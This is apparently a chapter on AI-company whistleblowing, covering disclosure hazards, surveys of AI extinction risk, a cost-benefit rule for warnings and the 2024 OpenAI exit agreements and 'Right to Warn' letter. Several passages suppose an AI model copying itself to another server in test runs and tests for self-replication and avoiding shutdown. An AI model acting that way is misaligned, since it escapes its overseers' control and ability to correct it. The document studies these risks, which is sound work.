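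The bare fact that a capability exists is harder to judge, as the first week of December 2026 showed. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't identify the affected systems. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies distinguished these weaknesses from the lattice results, supported a faster move to the new standards, and declined to publish their methods.

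People who run computer systems could act on this warning without knowing how the attacks worked, but it still revealed more than it stated. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security specialist Christopher Soghoian (2026) describes how one cryptographer inferred a likely target from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance, and an attacker could do the same. The warning was also too vague for most people to judge how worried to be. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts were urging calm within a day. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will itself knock out important systems.

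On balance, the agencies were probably right to speak, because defenders already had replacement standards they could adopt. When defenders can do nothing, announcing a capability gives attackers a hint and only frightens everyone else. An employee considering such an announcement should therefore ask what readers could usefully do in response.

Facts about process are usually much safer to publish. The important thing Boisjoly and Ebeling told National Public Radio was that managers had overruled the engineers, which would not help anyone build or attack a rocket. Similarly, Mulloy's repeated waivers of the launch constraint showed a lot about how NASA treated the joint without giving any of its dimensions.

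An employee of an AI company could make an equally harmless disclosure. If the company had promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, the employee could reveal that it released its latest model on 3 May and finished the test on 20 May, without disclosing any biology. A reporter could ask the company whether the dates are right, and a regulator with the power to demand records could check them. Neither would have to settle how dangerous the model is, which experts may disagree about. The dates would prove that the company released the model before it knew the result, but not that the model is dangerous, because the late test may have found nothing.

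If a monitor that catches attackers is still switched off, announcing this tells them when to strike, so the employee should go to a regulator first and to the public only after the monitor is back on. News that a company cancelled a release after a biology test also reveals something about what the model can do. Publishing who said what in a meeting can make people less frank in the next one. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged members from voicing dissent. This is a reason to give dissenters' names to a regulator but not to the press.

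### When hazard is a pretext

Companies have an incentive to describe embarrassing facts as dangerous. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests and that "secrecy breeds corruption." Employees have particular reason to worry because the AI company dismissals of 2026 were over sensitive information, a term broad enough to cover all four kinds of disclosure.

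In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government, but they withheld the exact timeline of the discoveries. They may have had a good reason, because a timeline could help outsiders estimate how hard the weaknesses were to find and which models could find them. But it would also show whether "promptly" meant days or months, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies withheld it more out of caution or self-protection.

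A company that says a fact is too dangerous to publish should at least have to explain the danger to someone who doesn't work for it. The flu board could hear that explanation because its members had clearances and neither research team employed them. For AI, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a new model, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The fear is realistic. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the December findings have promised secrecy and risk being shut out of the most important event in their field if they talk.

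Moving the decision to the government doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit from a weakness that few others know about. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denies slowing that research. Such rules might well keep attacks out of the wrong hands, but they would also give the agency a say over which employees could see the evidence.

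None of this makes it safe for employees to publish whatever they judge harmless. Holtcamp gives the example of researchers who published a way to make a mouse virus more lethal. They had no access to classified information about smallpox that might have helped them judge whether someone could misuse the technique. The risk also grows with the number of people who can publish. Suppose 20 employees know a detail that should stay secret, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Colleagues who talk to each other don't judge independently, so the real figure could be much lower, but the most confident person still decides for everyone. A mistaken decision to publish an attack also can't be reversed, unlike the launch delay that a mistaken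 O-ring warning would have caused.

An employee who suspects a pretext can avoid that gamble by disclosing the dispute without revealing the details of the finding. They can say publicly that the company has withheld a safety finding, that they think its reason is bad, and that they want a named outside body to examine it. If the company refuses to let anyone look, the employee can publish that refusal, since it is also a fact about process.

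## 2022 to 2026: Harms without precedent and experts who disagree

A warning can be safe to publish and still be hard to judge. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade was more than 10 percent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). McGreevy (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Hubinger was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. The forecast contained nothing useful to attackers, but nobody can test it the way Thiokol tested an O-ring, and some equally prominent researchers think the chance is close to zero.

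Nobody has a base rate for human extinction by AI, and the experts disagree. An employee in Hubinger's position still has to decide what they can reasonably conclude and whether that justifies a warning.

### Harms that have never happened

No AI system has caused human extinction or permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases to count. Any base rate has to come from similar events, and people disagree about which events are similar. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such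 as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both readings of history are reasonable, but they lead to very different starting probabilities.

This makes De George's first condition, that the product will do serious harm, hard to apply. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent thinks it probably won't happen, so they don't meet the condition if it is read literally. Thiokol's engineers wouldn't have met it either, if the statisticians' later estimate of at least 13 percent was about right. The condition makes more sense if it requires a serious risk of harm, though that leaves open how large the risk has to be.

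The fourth condition, evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, is harder to meet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known figures' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). They don't all define catastrophe the same way, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The fifth condition, strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm, can't be met because there is no record of anyone averting an AI catastrophe by speaking up.

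An employee can still tell superiors and go to the board, as the second and third conditions require. So De George's rule, read this way, permits the employee to go public but does not require it. The same was true for Parnas.

The DC-10 that lost its door over Windsor landed safely, and the accident showed that the latches were weak. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doubts that AI developers can count on learning from a survivable accident, because losing control of a system more capable than its makers would be irreversible. Smaller accidents may well come first, but an employee who waits for one before giving a warning can't be sure of that.

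### Harms with no single decision behind them

Some people fear that humans could gradually lose influence without any system rebelling or any dramatic accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen.

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
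2. As AI gets better and cheaper, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. Each one has a good reason to hand over more work and more decisions.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people's spending has less effect on what the economy produces. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and have less need to please voters, much as some oil-rich states do now.
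4. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and culture, which makes further replacement easier.
5. People end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps while the economy is still growing quickly.

These harms can occur without anyone intending them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event.

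Suppose an AI company sells a bank a model that will replace 500 loan officers. The sale is legal, the bank saves money and customers may get their loans sooner. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, thousands of such sales could together do enormous harm, but this one does almost none of it. An employee who objects to the sale will struggle to meet most of De George's conditions. The harm is hard to attribute to "the product". The employee can go to the board, but if the board cancels the sale, a competitor will probably make it. For the same reason, an impartial observer might accept the whole theory and still not think the company's policy is wrong, and a newspaper story would prevent very little.

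Gradual disempowerment has no identifiable victim and no past cases to count. Smoking is also a diffuse harm, since it kills over decades and no single cigarette is responsible, but doctors could count the deaths and compare smokers with non-smokers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of the systems they worry about have no outside reference point for measuring how well those systems serve people. The theory also has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and an employee can't confirm that from inside one company.

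The employee may still know smaller things worth reporting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Staff could supply those figures for their own company. They might also know that the company publicly supports a regulation while privately lobbying against it. A reader could object to that without accepting any theory about the future, because it would be a decision that someone made on a particular date.

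### What researchers said in 2022 and 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers, which they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2023 each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

- What is the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? (1,321 answers)
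- What is the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome? (661 answers)
- What is the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? (655 answers)

The median was 5 percent for the first and third questions and 10 percent for the second, which asked about losing control of AI. This is odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. The answers to the general question and the question about control differed less than their medians did. About 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the general question, compared with 51 percent on the question about control, a difference that could be due to chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in the answers can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

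Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the survey questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human extinction. Only 15 percent of the invited researchers responded, and they may have been mostly the frightened ones. Grace counters in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the last page. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

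That last result is good evidence that the sample wasn't biased, but it gives little support to the 5 percent figure. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Researchers at University College London instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4 percent of 3,718 responses named existential risk and 1 percent named disempowerment, while 10.6 percent named malicious use. Karanam presents this as a corrective to the extinction headlines. The results do count against the idea that researchers think about little else, but they don't contradict the 5 percent figure. Someone can believe there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and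 still worry more about fake news, which they see every day.

### Newer forecasts

More recent studies cover nearer dates and define the harm more carefully. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

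IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". Saeri and colleagues more cautiously describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and chose 10 percent only as a convenient threshold for comparison. Their definition also treats a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm, which works out at $100,000 a life. An expert who expected a very expensive computer virus could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

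The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that another panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave such an event, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

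The Delphi experts had put a single category of risk at 21.5 percent over nearly the same period, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Method explains part of the gap. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and they include intangible harms. Even so, two large panels that answered within about a year of each other disagreed widely on what should be one of the easier questions.

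The 2026 panel also forecast much larger disasters, in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. These forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. The table shows them alongside some earlier results. Its first two rows come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise. Its last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the first of the 2023 questions for people attending an event at Harvard.

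| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
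| Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its answer. The wording of a question can also mislead. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the 2026 panel's organisers had earlier asked members what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress in 2030. The published report mistook the answers for the probability of rapid progress.

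Track records don't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Whether a survey makes a warning reasonable

As Grace points out, the surveys disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A manager can't fairly dismiss an employee as a crank for giving a probability that over 40 percent of published researchers also gave.

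*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of around 10 to 25 percent in interviews and have kept building AI. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, and the executives may have had other outcomes or dates in mind. Still, it seems that an Anthropic employee who puts the risk at 10 percent may not disagree with the company about its size. The dispute is then over whether the company should continue despite the risk. That question is the second half of De George's fourth condition, and a survey of probabilities cannot answer it.

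Surveys of policy preferences come a little closer. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, and 39 percent said faster progress would. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but an employee who wants a slowdown is hardly an outlier among researchers now.

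Counting expert opinions has limits, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, although highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That could be a reason to give more weight to people who have studied the subject, but many of them presumably studied it because they were already worried. In 2023, 55 percent of researchers thought people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

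Surveys can support the claim that AI in general might be dangerous, but none covers a particular company's next model. An employee who says that a specific release is dangerous needs other grounds.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose the employee has a probability in mind, however shaky. A simple rule for whether to act on it is to warn if

*p* × *H* × *a* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm if nobody warns, *H* is its size, *a* is the chance that the warning averts it, and *C* is the cost of warning.

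The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a warning has a 1 percent chance of averting a harm of $100 billion, the threshold from the Delphi study. The warning costs $5 million, counting the employee's lost career, the lawyers and the time other people spend investigating. The sceptic puts the probability of the harm at 0.12 percent and the worrier puts it at 20 percent, the medians their two groups reached at the end of the 2023 collaboration. Those medians were forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100, so here they only represent two outlooks. A third person accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent.

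On these assumptions, the warning is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability above 0.5 percent, so the sceptic would stay quiet and the other two would speak.

But false alarms also cost something. If no disaster was coming, the warning may have delayed a useful product, frightened people or led to a bad law. Call this cost *F*. It arises only when the harm wasn't going to happen, so the rule becomes

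*p* × *H* × *a* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

With *F* at $50 million, the break-even probability rises from 0.5 percent to about 5.2 percent.

| | Sceptic | Median researcher | Worrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of harm | 0.12% | 5% | 20% |
| Expected benefit of warning | $1.2 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Cost, ignoring false alarms | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost, including false alarms | $54.9 million | $52.5 million | $45 million |

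Now only the worrier should go public. The median researcher falls $2.5 million short of the threshold for doing so, and a slightly different guess about any of the inputs would reverse that result.

The researcher also has cheaper options. Suppose a confidential report to a regulator is half as likely as going to the press to avert the harm, but costs only $1 million, plus $9 million if the alarm is false. The break-even probability falls to about 2 percent, so the researcher should go to the regulator even though going to the press isn't quite worth it. This supports De George's view that an employee should try quieter channels first.

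Even if everyone's probabilities are accurate, about 19 out of 20 warnings from people at the break-even point of around 5 percent will be followed by no disaster. Those warnings will look like mistakes to the public, and people who judge each warning by whether the disaster came will soon stop listening. Critics already have one such example in OpenAI's early alarm about GPT-2.

A worrier may expect a second, equally dangerous release later, when another warning would again be worth $200 million. If a false alarm now would halve the chance that anyone heeds the second warning, that adds an expected cost of $80 million, and speaking now is still worthwhile. If a false alarm would destroy the worrier's credibility completely, it adds $160 million, which brings the total cost to $205 million, and the worrier should wait. But waiting makes sense only if there will be a second chance, and someone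 who fears an irreversible loss of control may doubt that.

### Very large stakes and very late agreement

The calculation stops being useful when the harm is human extinction. If *H* is the lives of 8 billion people, *p* is one in a million and *a* is 1 percent, the warning saves 80 lives on average, which is worth more than almost anyone's career. Almost any fear would pass this test, including invented ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) rightly argues that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. But a rule that approves almost every warning doesn't help an employee decide whether to give a particular one, or a regulator decide which to read first.

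The value of *a* causes much of the trouble, because a warning can also make things worse, for instance by slowing a careful company while a reckless one overtakes it. If a warning has a 1 percent chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.9 percent chance of causing one, the net figure is 0.1 percent. If nobody can tell which chance is larger, multiplying by 8 billion increases the uncertainty without strengthening the case for speaking. For extinction, then, it seems wiser to look first at the employee's evidence and not to let the stakes make up for weak evidence.

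The opposite policy, waiting until the experts agree, works no better. In the 2023 collaboration, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks and the typical worried participant spent 31. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median risk estimate only moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer together. The answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap. Companies will release many models before then, and if the experts ever do agree that a system is dangerous, an employee's warning will add little.

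Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a sensible compromise between these positions. She proposes that staff at a hypothetical government-run AI project be required to report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level at which the project would have to stop. Such a report doesn't accuse anyone of causing a catastrophe, and little is lost if the capability turns out to be harmless. She would require whistleblowers to have only a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This test is much easier to meet than De George's, because someone can hold that belief without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

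### Forecasts and facts

Much of the difficulty comes from treating every AI warning as a forecast. Hubinger's 10 percent is a forecast. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes another from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential early paper on AI safety and says there is now "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. Experts can dispute such forecasts for years. An insider's forecast may deserve extra weight because they have seen unreleased models, but outsiders can't tell how much unless the insider says what they saw.

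Suppose an employee says that an unreleased model tried to copy itself to another server in 40 of 1,000 test runs, and that a manager deleted the result from the safety report. An investigator could check both claims, just as they could check the dates of a late safety test, without settling what they mean for humanity. The deletion would be wrong even if the model's behaviour proved harmless. So the employee could meet De George's fourth condition for the claim about the deletion but fall far short of it for a warning about extinction.

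The 2023 collaboration gives another reason to prefer facts. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments with many steps, but expected to change their minds if they saw demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. One of the questions whose answer would most affect the two groups' views was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate by itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. An employee who has run these tests may therefore have the evidence both sides asked for, whatever the results.

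Suppose, again for illustration, that a test result is ten times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Multiplying each person's odds by ten raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.12 percent to about 1.2 percent and the worrier's from 20 percent to about 71 percent. They still disagree widely about the risk. But on the earlier numbers, and ignoring false alarms, the sceptic's estimate is now above the 0.5 percent threshold, so the sceptic agrees that someone should give the warning.

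## 2024: AI employees ask for a right to warn

Employers can make warnings expensive for the people who give them. In early 2024 an OpenAI employee who wanted to criticise the company after leaving risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars. The risk came from exit paperwork, which few outsiders knew about because it also forbade anyone to mention it.

### The exit agreements

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on the news site Vox on 17 May, revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. The company paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested, or became theirs, over time. When they left, it asked them to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Even acknowledging that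 the agreement existed was a breach. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo had refused. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. He resigned in April 2024. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, while *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $2 million. AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI whistleblowers, reports that the equity made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

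Risking that much money is good evidence that Kokotajlo meant what he said. It partly counters the kind of suspicion about motives that the General Electric engineers faced in 1976. It doesn't show that he was right, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

OpenAI retreated quickly. On 18 May Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision his responsibility, but Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as adding that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Days later Gizmodo reported on documents leaked to Vox, which included terms signed by Altman and other executives that put former employees' equity at risk. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because an executive can sign a document without reading every clause.

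On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, except where the company had promised not to criticise them in return; most were released. In a statement to CNBC, carried by NBC Los Angeles, it said it would drop the ban from its standard paperwork.

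Confidentiality agreements stayed in force, including the one Kokotajlo had signed when he joined. A non-disparagement agreement can stop someone from calling a company reckless even on the basis of public facts, and by the end of May most former OpenAI employees were free of that restriction. Their confidentiality agreements still stopped them from revealing private facts that might prove such a claim.

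### The letter of 4 June

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working at a frontier company. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

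The signatories began with risks that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that might end in human extinction. They thought scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks. But the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe special corporate structures could overcome them. The companies also knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

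This makes the right to warn a stopgap for missing regulation. The General Electric engineers were free to speak, and a regulator had staff who could check what they said. AI employees in 2024 would have needed a right to warn partly because they had no such regulator.

### Dangerous but lawful

The letter's central legal claim is that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories are not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold (2025) largely agree in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, noting that California's general whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies, covered only reports of lawbreaking.

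They illustrate the gap with an imaginary company whose routine safety test shows that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could bypass, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that applied after a disaster, but until then it is very uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal. An employee who lost their job for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency might have no legal remedy.

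An engineer who objected to launching a shuttle in the cold was not reporting a crime either, and Grace Pierce lost her case over saccharin partly because scientists disputed the danger. But agencies had detailed technical rules for aircraft and reactors, so an engineer could sometimes report a danger as a violation of those rules, while an AI employee had few such rules to cite.

US law sometimes protects workers who report dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold point out that it protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. The signatories therefore wanted a protection that some other workers already had, and in 2025 legislators began to write it into state laws and federal bills.

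The claim is a little too sweeping when a company has lied. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that laws protecting reports of financial irregularities might cover AI employees who can frame their concerns as financial irregularities. An employee who says the company misled investors about a safety test may therefore be better protected than one who says it tested honestly and released a dangerous model anyway.

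According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and made workers give up their right to whistleblower payments. They said both terms broke federal law. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop such reports. Existing law covered the complaint because it concerned the company's contracts rather than the risks of AI.

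### Four principles and their engineering relatives

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish that criticism by holding back vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
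3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The closest precedent for the ban on silencing agreements is the IEEE's 1975 brief for the BART engineers, which argued that an implied promise in their contracts protected them from dismissal. Under OpenAI's agreements, people who had already left could lose pay they had already earned. The AI employees therefore asked for an express promise that also protected former staff and their equity.

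The anonymous channel the AI employees proposed combines the IEEE's short-lived ethics hotline with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. Unlike the NRC's procedure, it would accept anonymous concerns. It would also send them to experts outside the company, because no US agency regulated AI models as the NRC regulates reactors. But the employees left out the most useful part of the NRC's procedure, the requirement that somebody answer. A company could comply by delivering every anonymous message to its board, even if the board ignored them all.

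The request for open criticism resembles the engineering codes that required members to notify the proper authority of any danger, but the signatories asked only for permission to warn. Permission suits a field where no licensing board could enforce a duty and where experts disagree about what is dangerous. The exception for trade secrets is a concession to the companies and does less for public safety, because a method of getting a model to help with an attack may not be a trade secret. The signatories addressed this only indirectly, by accepting that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

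The protection for publishing after other processes fail makes De George's third condition, exhausting internal channels, depend on what the company provides. The signatories agreed to use an adequate anonymous process first once the company had built one, but employees would remain free to go public until then. This gives the company a reason to build the process. However, the letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, or how long an employee must wait for an answer. Security researchers avoid an indefinite wait by setting a deadline.

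### De George's conditions, applied to the signatories

De George's first condition is serious and considerable harm. Extinction qualifies, but the letter describes it only as a possible result of losing control of AI and gives no probability. Kokotajlo went further and put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. The worst harms the letter describes concern future systems more than the chatbots on sale in 2024. The signatories meet the condition if a serious risk is enough and one accepts that the risk is real.

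The signatories do better on telling superiors. Kokotajlo took his concern to the chief executive, the highest person an employee can reach without approaching the board. AIWI treats Kokotajlo and the other signatories as a single case and found that they used internal channels first. The letter doesn't describe what each of the thirteen had told their managers.

OpenAI employees had good reason to doubt that a complaint to the new board would achieve much. The previous directors had fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, but he returned within days and most of them left. Verma and Tiku report in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* that Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI reportedly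 fired in April 2024 for leaking, says the company had earlier admonished him for sharing a memo about security with the board.

Their colleagues' financial interests gave the signatories another reason to doubt internal channels. Most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and their equity stood to be worth millions if the company grew. A dissenter could expect little support from colleagues whose wealth depended on the next product. But OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in April and announced a new safety committee about a week before the letter. De George's original wording requires employees to exhaust internal channels, even ones they doubt, so some signatories probably had further steps to take. Under TU Delft's softer version, which excuses unreasonable steps, the signatories have a strong case.

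Their case is much weaker on documented evidence, and the letter contains none about any particular model. In the New York Times report, Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but it was the kind of claim that an investigator with access to both companies' records could have settled, whatever they thought about extinction risk.

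The exit agreements were the best-documented part of the affair. Piper had seen one, and others later leaked. They would convince an impartial observer that OpenAI had attached a heavy penalty to criticism, but not that its models were dangerous, which is what De George's fourth condition requires someone warning about a product to show.

The signatories had no strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm. They knew that publicity could change contracts, because OpenAI had backed down within six days of Piper's article, but a company's contracts are far easier to change than its plans for more powerful models. Under De George's rule, the signatories were therefore permitted but not obliged to go public, assuming they had done enough internally.

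### Replies and critics

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Google and Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Washington Post. OpenAI's answer covered a small part of the request. The signatories had complained that they could speak only to the companies that might be failing to act, and reports made to a company hotline still go to the company.

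Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, made the strongest criticism. Its author, a technology journalist sympathetic to insiders who warn early, found no startling allegations in the letter and only one specific complaint, the disputed one about Bing. He expected readers to take the letter as confirming what they already believed about AI safety. Other critics noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement they accused of promoting doomsday scenarios. Those ties, like the General Electric engineers' evening classes, have no bearing on whether employees should be free to speak.

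The letter asked for channels to raise concerns and wasn't meant to disclose a danger, so De George's conditions for revealing a hazard don't apply to it. Employees don't need proof of a danger to ask for a way to report one. Even if the signatories are wrong about extinction, they could still be right that a company shouldn't be able to take away a former employee's savings for discussing the risk.

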